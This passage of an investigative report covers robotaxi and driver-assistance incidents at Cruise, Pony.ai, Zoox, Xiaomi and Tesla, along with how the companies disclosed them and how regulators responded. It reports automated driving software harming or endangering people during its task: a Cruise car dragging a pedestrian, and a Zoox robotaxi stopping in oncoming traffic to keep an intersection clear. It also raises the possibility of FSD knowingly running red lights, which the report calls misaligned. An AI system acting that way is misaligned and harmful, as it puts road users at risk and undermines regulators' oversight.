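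Before the NHTSA meeting, a deputy general counsel at Cruise called the second movement the "biggest issue candidly", and the team prepared an answer in case NHTSA asked why the car had moved. NHTSA's staff didn't ask, because they could not see the movement in the video. Two of them thanked Cruise for it and said it was worth a thousand words. After the DMV meeting, the same lawyer wrote to a colleague that "no regulator has really clued in that we moved", but nobody at Cruise called the regulators back to tell them.

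The written reports were worse, because a bad connection can't explain why the first two left out the dragging. Under its Standing General Order, NHTSA asked for a description of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise assigned the reports to a paralegal, who said he didn't know about the dragging. The deputy general counsel and the communications director approved his draft without discussing whether to add it. A week later, the paralegal asked colleagues for updates, misunderstood a reply about the woman's medical condition, and filed a second report saying there was nothing new. No lawyer reviewed it. Cruise first included the dragging in a third report, on November 3, after GM urged it to.

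### The suspension

The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency. On October 10 it asked Cruise for footage from all nine cameras. Cruise offered to show officials a recording instead of sending one, and on October 13 it played them a nine-minute video from six cameras. The video left out the low front views that showed the impact and the pullover most clearly. The officials said they wanted the 45-second version, and Cruise uploaded it that day. At a meeting on October 16, the officials accused Cruise of misleading them.

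The same day, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians. It cited four incidents, two of which it knew about only from social media. Cruise's staff had tried to talk the agency out of opening it, and had prepared talking points describing such investigations as "punitive" and "reputationally harmful".

On October 24 the DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits. The DMV gave two reasons in its order (California DMV, 2023). The pullover had increased the risk of further injury to the woman and suggested that Cruise's cars could not respond safely to such incidents. Cruise's failure to disclose it had also made it harder for the DMV to judge whether the cars were safe. In its public statement, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the department also cited a rule against misrepresenting safety information.

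Vogt had phoned Gordon that morning to ask for an alternative to suspension. By his own account, he asked whether the DMV really wanted to suspend a permit "based on human led accident". But the DMV was objecting to what Cruise's car and staff had done after the accident.

The order still allowed Cruise to test in California with safety drivers, and it did not apply in Arizona or Texas. On October 27 Cruise told NHTSA that it was pausing driverless operations everywhere. Cruise said in a January 2024 blog post that it later stopped supervised and manual driving too. On November 2 Cruise filed a recall of 950 driving systems, with a software update that it said would have kept the car still on October 2.

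Vogt resigned in November. In December nine more people, including leaders in the legal, government affairs and safety teams, left over the company's response to the crash, and Cruise cut 24% of its workforce.

### Whether Cruise meant to deceive

Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence it had reviewed did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward government. Its best argument against intent is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours and played it to three city departments that afternoon. A company trying to hide the dragging from the DMV would be unlikely to have shown it to agencies that could pass it on, as one evidently did.

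Some evidence pointed the other way. Two people recalled hearing that a Cruise employee had come out of the DMV meeting relieved, and one of them remembered the phrase "we dodged a bullet". Quinn Emanuel replied that relief afterward does not prove a plan beforehand. That is fair, but the relief does suggest that some people at Cruise realized the DMV had missed something important and did not correct it. The firm also could not determine which video the DMV had seen. It did not interview any regulators, an examination of Wood's computer was inconclusive, and one Cruise employee who attended the meeting shared the DMV's recollection.

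In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith criticized the scope of the firm's report. GM was one of the firm's clients, and the report quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but omitted GM's, even though GM had pushed Cruise to disclose the dragging to NHTSA. Smith also objected that Exponent's analysis was heavily redacted, with Cruise concealing even the number of cameras on its car.

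He mainly argued that Cruise had clearly misled the public, whatever happened in the meetings with regulators, and that at some stage this became intentional. He thought the details Quinn Emanuel reported supported that conclusion, but that the firm had been too mild in its criticism. The details do support his conclusion. Cruise's leaders learned that the car had dragged the woman, discussed whether to correct the statement, and chose not to, while their staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately.

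Luu was less shocked, and thought Cruise had probably been more open than most large technology companies would be, which, if true, is a reason to worry about technology companies running cars. The former executive Luu spoke to suggested that companies get good at handling incidents by dealing with many small ones, and become "terrible" at it if they can cover up small ones until a big one happens.

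In November 2024 Cruise admitted to a federal criminal charge of providing a false record to NHTSA "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" the investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. Cruise paid a $500,000 fine and signed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which required it to run a safety compliance program and report on it every year. If Cruise broke the terms, prosecutors could take the case to court. They gave it credit for investigating itself, publishing the results, and parting ways with the employees responsible.

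This is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding, but does not flatly contradict it. The law firm's case for good faith rests mainly on the video, while the criminal charge concerned the written report. A company can also admit a charge for reasons other than its truth, such as avoiding a trial. But a lawyer who called the second movement the biggest issue that morning approved a report that afternoon that left it out, and the admission fits that fact better than poor coordination does. On the evidence as a whole, some of Cruise's people knowingly left regulators with a false impression, but the company probably did not set out to hide the dragging from every regulator.

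### The penalties and the end of Cruise

The CPUC had ordered Cruise in December 2023 to explain why it should not be punished for giving incomplete information and making misleading public comments. Cruise offered $75,000. A judge at the CPUC asked why it should not pay $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 a day for the 15 days before the commission got a full account. Cruise raised its offer to that amount, and in June 2024 the commission ordered it to pay. Regulators rejected calls for an independent investigation, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024). Cruise's permit to carry passengers stayed suspended, according to NBC Bay Area's *CPUC orders Cruise to pay $112,500 in penalties*.

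On September 30, 2024, NHTSA announced a consent order over Cruise's incomplete crash reports. Cruise had to pay $1.5 million, report regularly on its operations and meet with NHTSA officials every quarter, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash*. NHTSA could extend the two-year order by a year, ABC News' *NHTSA* reported.

Meanwhile, in the spring of 2024, Cruise sent cars back onto the streets of Phoenix with people driving them, then let the software drive with safety drivers on board. It later added Dallas and Houston, and in the fall it returned to the Bay Area with a handful of supervised cars. GM agreed to put another $850 million into the company, according to a headline on EVMagz.

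On December 10, 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding robotaxis. It had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016. GM said that expanding the business would take too much time and money in an increasingly competitive market, and that it would move Cruise's engineers to work on driver assistance systems for private cars. Cruise never resumed driverless service, so its fix for the pullover problem was never tested on public streets without a safety driver in the car.

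### The crash or the handling

Cruise's three government penalties for the way it handled the crash totaled about $2.1 million, less than the $8 million that SFist reported it paid to settle with the injured woman. These sums were small for a company on which GM had spent billions.

The loss of its permits mattered far more, and the DMV had based that decision on both the car's behavior and Cruise's silence. If Cruise had described the dragging on October 3, the DMV might still have suspended the permits, because the car's own action had badly hurt someone. But the DMV had responded to the fire engine collision by shrinking the fleet, and in October it waited three weeks before acting, so it might have imposed a similar restriction on a company that was open and preparing a fix. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound", and Cruise still had no driverless permits in California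 more than a year after it had corrected the software.

It is less clear that Cruise's handling of the dragging caused its closure. GM was still willing to invest in mid-2024, and it cited cost and competition when it stopped. The lost year made both worse, because Waymo kept expanding while Cruise repeated earlier stages. But robotaxis were already expensive for GM before October 2023.

Cruise's driverless cars kept carrying passengers through San Francisco under the same pullover rules from October 3 to October 24, which exposed other people to some of the risk as well. For the first ten days, the agency with the power to stop the cars did not have the full video. Cruise told NHTSA that its later decision to pause was unrelated to any new incident on the road.

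## Pony.ai, Zoox and Xiaomi, 2021 to 2026

Pony.ai had only three cars with the faulty software when one of them crashed in 2021, and Zoox had a few hundred cars when it began a series of recalls in 2025. Tesla, by comparison, had two million cars to update in 2023, and Cruise was hoping to run more robotaxis when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Xiaomi, like Tesla, sold large numbers of cars to the public, but it sold them in China, where the government had just begun to vet some software updates before release.

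### Pony.ai's rounding error

Pony.ai, a Toyota-backed Chinese start-up, was the eighth company to get a California permit for driverless testing, according to the South China Morning Post's *California suspends Pony.ai’s driverless testing permit after solo collision*. On October 28, 2021, the software in one of its driverless cars shut down on a street in Fremont. Less than two and a half seconds later, the car hit a street sign on the median, but nobody was hurt.

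A diagnostic check in Pony.ai's software wrongly flagged a tiny difference between two calculations of the car's position as a location error and switched off the whole driving system, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022). Such differences can arise because computers store most fractions only approximately. Pony.ai corrected the check that evening and updated its other cars the next day.

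That fix removed the false alarm, but Pony.ai did not report changing what the car did after an alarm, which may have been the bigger problem. When the system shuts down, a safety driver can take over, but an empty car is left moving with nobody in control. A real location fault might therefore have ended the same way as the false alarm.

California suspended Pony.ai's driverless permit in November, six months after granting it, and announced the decision in December. It had never suspended a driverless permit before. Pony.ai also suspended its testing program, according to Automotive Fleet.

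In February 2022, NHTSA told Pony.ai that it believed the software had a safety defect and asked for a recall. Pony.ai filed a recall of its fleet of three cars on March 3, four months after fixing the fault. It was the first recall of an automated driving system. Pony.ai pointed out that it had never sold the system and owned every affected car, so it had no other owners to notify. The recall's main practical effect was to make a description of the fault public, so other developers could read it.

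Three weeks later, NHTSA opened an audit of whether Pony.ai had reported the crash accurately and on time. Pony.ai had filed its first report on November 12 and three more by December 15. According to CBS News, the rules at the time gave companies one day to report a crash that caused an injury, set off an air bag or required a tow, and until the 15th of the next month to report less serious ones. The first report was therefore on time only if the crash counted as less serious. Pony.ai said it had made "a good faith effort" to comply, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA to Review if Pony.ai Complied With Crash Reporting Order* (2022).

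In May 2022 California also revoked Pony.ai's permit to test with safety drivers. While reviewing the company's renewal application, the DMV found numerous violations on the drivers' driving records, according to UPI (2022). The Robot Report wrote that the concerns involved three of the company's 71 safety drivers. Pony.ai replied that it had reported no injuries in 6.8 million test miles since 2017, according to TechNode (2022). That is a decent record, but it doesn't explain why the company failed to keep track of the driving records of the people it relied on to catch its software's mistakes.

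Pony.ai lost both permits within seven months of a crash in which nobody was hurt. The same department asked Cruise to halve its fleet after a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire engine in 2023 and its passenger went to the hospital. The cases differ, since Pony.ai's software had stopped driving altogether, but a regulator may also find it easier to shut down a few test cars than a taxi service.

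### Zoox's five recalls

Zoox, which Amazon owns, tests its software in two kinds of vehicle. One is an ordinary car with added sensors and a safety driver. The other is a robotaxi with no steering wheel, in which two rows of passengers face each other. Zoox filed five software recalls between March 2025 and July 2026:

| First incident | What went wrong | What Zoox stopped | Time until all cars had the fix |
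|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Test cars braked needlessly, and motorcycles hit them from behind | Took interim measures it did not describe | About six months |
| April 8, 2025 | A robotaxi hit a car that was coming out of a driveway | All driverless service, then only on faster roads | 9 days |
| May 8, 2025 | A robotaxi began to move beside a fallen scooter rider | All driverless service | 13 days |
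| August 26, 2025 | Cars crossed lane lines near intersections | Reported no stop | Almost four months |
| June 20, 2026 | A robotaxi drove into a smoke-covered fire scene | Reported no stop; later kept cars away from active fires | 25 days |

The braking faults injured two motorcyclists within five days. In Las Vegas, the software braked too hard for a cyclist beside the car, and in San Francisco it wrongly predicted a collision with a motorcycle that was passing between lanes. Uber had limited its software's braking in 2018 to avoid this kind of crash.

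NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, and Zoox argued for months that neither fault was a defect, because the situations were rare and the harm was minor. In March 2025 it agreed to a recall "in light of NHTSA's position", according to the chronology it gave NHTSA. It had already replaced the software by then, and said that neither fault had recurred. Hard braking in general has continued, and Mogg (2026), in *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, reported that it had hurt test drivers at Waymo and Zoox. The software can brake hard for many reasons, so this doesn't show that the 2024 fix failed.

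### A wrong prediction and a lost pedestrian

In the Las Vegas collision of April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi approached a car creeping out of a driveway. The software predicted that the car would continue into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi slowed and steered right, apparently to pass behind the car, but the car stopped in the shoulder lane, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Software Recall After Self-Driving Crash* (2025). The robotaxi braked hard but still hit the car. Nobody was injured.

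Zoox's software made what NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes as an "inaccurately confident prediction" about whether a driver creeping forward would go or wait, and planned a path that worked only if the prediction was right. Zoox found in simulation that this error would cause a collision only above 40 mph, presumably because a slower car has time to change its plan. Two days after the crash, Zoox restarted driverless service in areas where its cars stayed below that speed, and kept them off faster roads in Las Vegas until the new software was ready.

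In San Francisco a month later, a person on an electric scooter hit a stopped, empty Zoox robotaxi and fell to the ground beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but didn't touch the rider, who had minor injuries from the fall. Zoox found that when a car was stationary or moving at less than about 1 mph, its software could lose track of a person lying in certain spots next to the car, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025).

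A similar thing had happened at Cruise 19 months earlier, when a car drove off with a woman underneath it. Zoox wrote that a separate system detects impacts and alerts its remote staff, and gave this as a reason the danger did not arise at higher speeds. It did not explain why the system had failed to keep the car still after the scooter hit it. Cruise had described its version of the problem in a public recall in 2023, but that evidently did not prevent a similar one at Zoox.

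Zoox was much more open than Cruise. It reported the scooter incident to NHTSA the next day, offered a phone call, and answered questions over the following two weeks. The outcome was also much easier to disclose, since the car had not hurt anyone by moving.

### Sixty-two lane crossings

On August 26, 2025, a Zoox robotaxi made a wide right turn, crossed partly into the opposing lane and stopped in front of oncoming traffic. Zoox then searched its driving data for similar cases and had found 62 needless lane crossings by December 5, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025). None caused a collision. The crossings happened when the software mislabeled double-parked vehicles, changed routes unexpectedly or clumsily tried to avoid blocking an intersection.

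The last of these comes closest to misaligned behavior. Keeping an intersection clear is a reasonable goal, but few people would want a car to do it by stopping in front of oncoming traffic.

Zoox found the pattern through its own monitoring and discussed it with NHTSA, even though the crash reporting order does not cover incidents without an impact. Incremental deployment is supposed to work this way. But Zoox reported no pause in service while it worked on the problem, and an update in November fixed only some of the causes, so other drivers faced the risk until December 19.

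Halting service completely in April and May had cost Zoox little. It owned all of the roughly 270 vehicles that needed the new software, the robotaxis in both incidents were empty, and it wasn't yet charging fares. Pony.ai had even less to lose by keeping a few test cars off the road. Cruise, by contrast, was running a paid service across San Francisco when its leaders refused to ground the fleet. Cost can't be the whole explanation, though, because Zoox still wasn't charging fares during the months of lane crossings. In 2025 it halted service after each of two collisions, including one with no injuries, but kept driving through dozens of errors that didn't cause a collision.

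### The fire scene and the larger fleet

On June 20, 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove through heavy smoke into an active fire scene with no traffic cones around it. It braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, then reversed with guidance from a remote worker. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the software could fail to detect and respond to heavy smoke. Zoox reviewed its records and found no other case. It decided to issue a recall on July 7 and filed the first report the next day, a week before the software update was ready.

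Two weeks after that update, NHTSA gave Zoox an exemption from rules that require human controls. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026), Zoox can put up to 2,500 robotaxis into commercial service in each of the next two years, compared with the 105 it recalled that July. It can charge for rides if state and local authorities agree. NHTSA requires extra reports on crashes and on cars that stop where they shouldn't, and can withdraw the exemption.

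Zoox's quick halts in 2025 are weak evidence of how it would act if it ran thousands of paid robotaxis, because stopping a fleet of that size would strand passengers and lose fare revenue.

### The Xiaomi crash in Anhui

Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of smartphones and household appliances, launched its first car, the SU7, in March 2024. The car's Navigate on Autopilot (NOA) feature, a Level 2 system, controls speed, changes lanes and takes ramps on highways.

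On the night of March 29, 2025, an SU7 was traveling at 116 km/h (72 mph) on an expressway in Anhui province with NOA on. Roadworks ahead had diverted traffic into the opposite lane. At 10:44:24 p.m. the car warned of an obstacle and began to slow. A second later the driver took over, steered left and pressed the brake pedal 31% of the way. The car hit a concrete barrier between two and four seconds after the warning, according to the log reproduced in Zhu's *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead*. It was still going about 97 km/h (60 mph). The car burned, and the three university students in it died.

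In KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash*, engineers said the car's sensors were one reason the warning was so short. This version of the SU7 had cameras and a radar but no lidar. The engineers said such systems can detect objects about 100 meters away on a highway but are much less reliable beyond 60 meters. A car traveling at 116 km/h covers 60 meters in less than two seconds. Xiaomi had therefore let NOA run at a speed where a late detection left the driver almost no time to react.

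The experts said the SU7's emergency braking should also have slowed the car much more. It apparently did not engage. Xiaomi's manual listed construction materials among the objects that the collision warning might miss, but the driver had told her worried mother that the technology was "proven", according to a Chinese news outlet that KrASIA cited.

She had also braked gently and steered sharply, which made it harder to slow down or keep control. NOA's last prompt to hold the wheel came more than seven minutes before the obstacle warning. The log does not show whether she was watching the road.

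### What Xiaomi published and recalled

Xiaomi sent a team to the area on March 30 and gave driving data to the authorities on March 31, according to Shen's *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three*. It published a statement and the log on April 1, three days after the crash. The statement did not mention deaths or injuries (Fortune, 2025). Xiaomi also said it had not yet had access to the wreck (Gizmochina, 2025). The car's owner, whose fiancée had died in the car, was skeptical of the company's account but confirmed that Xiaomi had phoned him at the time it stated.

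Like Tesla, Xiaomi emphasized that a human was in control just before the crash. But Xiaomi's log was more useful than Tesla's 2018 post about Walter Huang, because it included times that let readers work out how little time the driver had. Tesla's post left out how long before the crash Huang's warnings had come. Xiaomi still chose which data to release, and nobody outside the investigation could check it.

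On September 19, Xiaomi recalled 116,887 of the more than 300,000 SU7s it had delivered, to give them an over-the-air update. *Xiaomi Auto to Recall Third of Delivered SU7 Amid ADAS Safety Risks* (Wu, 2025) reports that China's market regulator said NOA could fail to recognize, warn about or handle some "extreme and special scenarios". The recall covered cars built as late as August 30, so Xiaomi had kept making cars with the defect for five months after the crash. Two days before the recall, China's industry ministry had published draft safety standards that included a test with highway roadworks, much like the scene in Anhui.

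### China's rules on updates and public testing

The government had begun tightening its rules before the crash. In a notice of February 25, 2025, the industry ministry and the market regulator set new requirements for approvals, recalls and over-the-air updates, according to CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*. A carmaker must file a detailed report before sending out an update and wait for approval if the update makes major changes, according to Energy Connects' *China Reining In Smart Driving Tech Weeks After Fatal Crash*. Some updates that fix safety defects go through the recall process, according to Just Auto. NHTSA had to press Tesla in 2021 about treating such updates as recalls.

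On April 16, eighteen days after the crash, the ministry called in nearly 60 representatives of carmakers. It told them to stop using the terms "smart driving" and "autonomous driving" in advertisements for driver assistance, according to Reuters' *China bans 'smart' and 'autonomous' driving terms from vehicle ads* (2025). Police had warned two days earlier that misleading advertisements could bring fines as high as five to ten times the cost of the advertisements.

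Leaked minutes of the meeting called for an end to public testing of driver assistance software and for less frequent updates, according to Xalq Qazeti's *China puts brakes on chaos in smart driving sector*. The ministry's public statement was milder, asking for rigorous testing, clear limits and honest advertising, according to *Chinese Regulator Forbids Carmakers From Overhyping Smart Driving Features* (Xiao, 2025). *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, later confirmed the main point, that the ministry had announced a ban on unregulated public testing in 2025.

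A ban on public testing rules out a program like Tesla's FSD Beta. Such a ban would not have prevented the Anhui crash if NOA counted as a finished feature. Companies will still learn of rare faults from customers after release.

A US company can find a fault, change the software and send it out the same night, and the regulator may hear about it afterward. In China, the company has to file the change first, and wait for approval if the change is major. Before customers get the software, the regulator can ask what the company tested. It could also stop a deliberate choice like Tesla's rolling stop, which a regulator could have spotted in a written description.

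Faults introduced by software updates are harder to catch by reviewing paperwork. An official reading Tesla's paperwork would probably have missed the false-braking fault of October 2021, as Tesla's own tests did. If a regulator had then needed to approve the correction, drivers might have gone without automatic emergency braking for longer. The effect of requiring approval depends largely on which changes count as major and whether urgent repairs can be approved faster.

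Less frequent updates also have a drawback. If companies save up their changes and release them together, engineers will find it harder to tell which change caused a new fault.

These rules mainly concern cars that people buy. In April 2026 China still had no mandatory national safety regulation for autonomous vehicles, and cities often set their own terms for robotaxis, according to Sidley. The firm also noted allegations that the authorities had censored reports of deadly crashes involving autonomous vehicles. If that is true, a lack of public reports about a Chinese robotaxi fleet is weak evidence that it drives safely.

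## Tesla's Full Self-Driving and robotaxis, 2024 to 2026

In the United States, where carmakers don't face China's checks on software updates, Tesla could keep selling and rewriting Full Self-Driving (FSD), now labeled "Supervised" instead of "Beta", while NHTSA investigated earlier versions. Between October 2024 and October 2026 the agency opened six cases about FSD, a related parking feature, Tesla's crash reporting and its new robotaxis:

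| Subject | Opened | Cars covered | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSD in poor visibility | October 2024 | 2.4 million, later 3.2 million | Engineering analysis since March 2026 |
| Actually Smart Summon | January 2025 | 2.6 million | Closed in April 2026 |
| Late crash reports | August 2025 | 2.6 million | No closure known |
| FSD running red lights and entering oncoming lanes | October 2025 | 2.9 million | Preliminary evaluation, no upgrade known |
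| Cybercab certification | September 2026 | About 1,000 | No closure known |
| Robotaxis speeding in school zones | October 2026 | About 1,000 | Petition, no decision known |

An open investigation doesn't restrict what a company can sell, so Tesla broke no rule by expanding in the meantime.

### Cameras without radar

Tesla's cars once had a forward radar as well as cameras. Radar measures distance with radio waves, so it still works in glare, fog or dust that can blind a camera. After Joshua Brown's death in 2016, Tesla gave the radar a larger role.

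In May 2021 Tesla announced that it would drop the radar from the Model 3 and Model Y and rely on cameras alone. According to 凤凰网科技, engineers had warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras, but Musk overruled them. He later conceded in a private message that combining cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than using cameras alone, but said no satisfactory radar was available.

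A second kind of sensor, such as radar, can detect an object that the cameras have missed, but it doesn't guarantee safety. Jeremy Banner's car had radar in 2019 and still drove under a truck. A car with only cameras has to work out from a poor image how much of the road is hidden. Glare can hide a stopped car and make the lane look empty.

Tesla responded with a "degradation detection system", software meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. Tesla sent it to existing cars as an update and installed it in new ones.

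### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA opened its visibility investigation after Tesla reported four crashes with FSD on. By March 2026 it had identified nine, one fatal and another causing an injury, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software had not recognized common conditions such as glare, or had warned the driver only just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes of this kind, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

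The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later, on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. NHTSA has not published enough to show when Tesla learned of the death. Tesla may have learned of it only shortly before reporting it, which would mean its monitoring had missed a fatal crash for months. If Tesla knew earlier, it reported the crash late and also waited to start on a fix.

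Tesla then analyzed the nine crashes and told NHTSA that the update might have affected three of them if the cars had had it. NHTSA suspects that the system is inadequate both with and without the update. After 17 months of investigation, the agency still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

Tesla described a more ambitious remedy on an earnings call in April 2025. It said that it had developed "direct photon-counting" and that this eliminated the loss of vision caused by glare. NHTSA has since asked for a technical description, test results and a list of the cars that have it.

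The count of nine crashes is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labeling had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering 3,203,754 cars. NHTSA said in the opening notice that it would also examine six more recent incidents.

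### "Radar Saves Us"

On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter with 24 numbered requests. One asked for all the emails, meeting notes and tests behind "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla had handed over earlier in the investigation. The agency called the document "particularly relevant" to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) pointed out that the request takes the investigation back to the decision to remove radar.

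The document is not public, and its title could fit anything from an engineer's protest to a list of near misses. If it shows that Tesla expected cameras to fail in these conditions, that would suggest the company knew about the risk of these crashes before release and accepted it.

NHTSA also asked why Tesla had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert in 2024, turning it from red to yellow and removing its chime. A silent yellow notice is a weak way to tell drivers that their car's view of the road is impaired, though there can be a good reason to tone down an alert, since drivers learn to ignore an alarm that sounds too often. NHTSA thinks the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they had to step in. In late 2023, Tesla had been negotiating the Autopilot recall, in which it made other warnings larger.

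NHTSA also asked how Tesla had reduced needless braking in poor visibility since April 2023, and whether this had made FSD more likely to miss real hazards. Uber had made a similar tradeoff when it delayed emergency braking before the Tempe crash.

NHTSA then listed 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asked whether each was accurate. Musk had written that FSD "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post saying it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. When a user asked whether he could text while using FSD, Musk answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." He had also praised a video in which a driver makes espresso, leans back out of reach of the steering wheel and talks about taking a nap. The agency asked Tesla to list every activity it considers acceptable while FSD is on.

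Tesla's manuals tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive. In 2025, Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Tesla to point out that these instructions conflicted with a feature that apparently encouraged drivers to turn on FSD when they seemed drowsy. A drowsy driver may well be safer with some assistance than with none, but FSD depends on an alert person to correct its mistakes, and Topka was concerned that Tesla was recommending it to people who might be unable to do that.

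Tesla had until August 12, 2026, to answer the July letter. A week before the deadline, it asked for six more weeks to answer eight of the requests, including the one about "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA agreed and moved the deadline for those eight to September 23, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). No public version of Tesla's answers was known as of early December.

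### Red lights and oncoming lanes

FSD can also drive dangerously in clear weather. On October 7, 2025, NHTSA opened PE25012, a preliminary evaluation of cars that broke traffic laws with FSD on. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 reports, describing 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. Of these reports, 44 came from complaints to the agency.

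In six of the crashes, a Tesla ran a red light at an intersection and collided with other vehicles. Some of the Teslas had apparently stopped, then driven on while the light was still red. Another 22 reports described cars that entered oncoming lanes, crossed double yellow lines or tried to turn the wrong way into a road. Eleven described cars using the wrong lane at an intersection, such as going straight from a turn-only lane.

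In its February 2023 recall, Tesla had promised to improve how FSD handled turn-only lanes. The new reports described the same kind of mistake, though the cause may have been different.

Several of the red-light incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA worked with the state police and the Maryland Transportation Authority, and concluded that the problem might be repeatable. Tesla then took action to address it at that intersection. A fix at one intersection doesn't show that FSD will work correctly at others with a similar layout.

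The published evidence does not show why the cars ran the lights. Some drivers complained that FSD did not detect the signal correctly or displayed the wrong one, which would be a perception failure. When a car stopped and then moved off, the software may have misidentified another lane's green light as its own. If the software detected the red light correctly and drove through it anyway, that would be misaligned behavior.

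Tesla describes FSD as a Level 2 system that needs a fully attentive driver, and NHTSA agrees that the driver remains responsible for obeying traffic laws. The agency is therefore asking whether the car's sudden moves leave the driver enough time to supervise it. In many of the Autopilot crashes NHTSA studied earlier, the hazard was visible for five seconds or more and the driver did nothing. Even an attentive driver waiting at a red light may have much less time to react if the car pulls away without warning.

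Tesla released an FSD update the same week and did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Carrier Management (2025). Tesla's own test results are much more favorable. In *Article 39*, a web page of evidence about FSD, the company reports no safety-critical events in more than 230,000 tests at traffic lights, crosswalks and other features of fixed routes in six European cities. The overall pass rate was above 99%, so up to about 2,300 tests could have failed.

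By December 3, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla how many similar incidents the company knew of, and whether an attentive driver could have intervened in each crash.

Tesla took months to answer NHTSA's information request. It had searched its records for words that people might use to describe a traffic violation, and in January it still had 8,313 results to check by hand, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). It expected to check about 300 a day, and then to analyze ten relevant incidents a week. Tesla said that answering three large NHTSA requests in short succession was "unduly burdensome."

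Tesla's complaint about workload is reasonable, since NHTSA had asked for a great deal at once. But the delay suggests that Tesla had no ready count of how often FSD ran red lights, a number that a company relying on its fleet to reveal mistakes would want for its own use. NHTSA granted Tesla two more extensions. The last, granted in March, gave Tesla until April 13 to describe its tests and software changes. That was more than six months into an evaluation that NHTSA aims to finish in eight.

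### Smart Summon and its six updates

NHTSA was quicker to accept Tesla's fixes for Actually Smart Summon, which lets an owner call a car across a parking lot with a phone. The agency opened a preliminary evaluation on January 6, 2025, and eventually counted 159 incidents, including 97 crashes. The cars mostly hit gates, posts and parked vehicles at low speed, according to NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026). Nobody was hurt, and fewer than 1% of the millions of sessions led to an incident.

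In two crashes, snow covered some or all of the front cameras' view, and the car drove into a parked vehicle without detecting that its view was blocked. The blocked view was visible on the owners' phones, so the owners could have stopped the car, but they didn't. FSD's crashes in poor visibility involve a similar failure at much higher speeds.

Tesla released two updates to detect blocked cameras nine days after the investigation opened, and two more before the end of the month. An update in February and another in November improved how the cars reacted to objects such as moving gates. NHTSA closed the case without a recall on April 3, 2026. Insurance Journal reported that Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

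In 2021 NHTSA insisted that updates that reduce an unreasonable safety risk require a recall. It accepted these six updates without one because the crashes were rare and minor, and it noted that closing the case did not mean that no defect existed. It did not report testing whether the updates reduced crashes. The Smart Summon case is therefore good evidence that Tesla can respond quickly to a regulator, but weaker evidence that its updates worked.

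### The late crash reports

NHTSA depends on Tesla's crash reports to find problems like these. By August 2025, Tesla had filed 2,308 of the roughly 2,600 Level 2 crash reports US companies had made since 2021, according to heise online's *US authority investigates*. NHTSA attributes this partly to Tesla being the largest maker of cars with Level 2 systems. Because Tesla files most of the reports, most of the agency's evidence about these systems is late if Tesla reports late.

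On August 19, 2025, NHTSA opened an audit, AQ25002, because Tesla had reported many crashes several months or more after they happened. Tesla was required to report most of them within one or five days of learning about them. According to NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. The agency listed more than 120 reports, including one for a crash that was among the nine in the visibility investigation.

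A long gap between a crash and a report doesn't prove that Tesla broke the rules, because Tesla may have learned of the crash late. In October 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla when it had learned of each crash, and whether there had been outages in its databases or faulty communication modules in its cars (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*). A letter from Senator Markey's office said that several fatal crashes had reportedly disabled the equipment that would have reported them.

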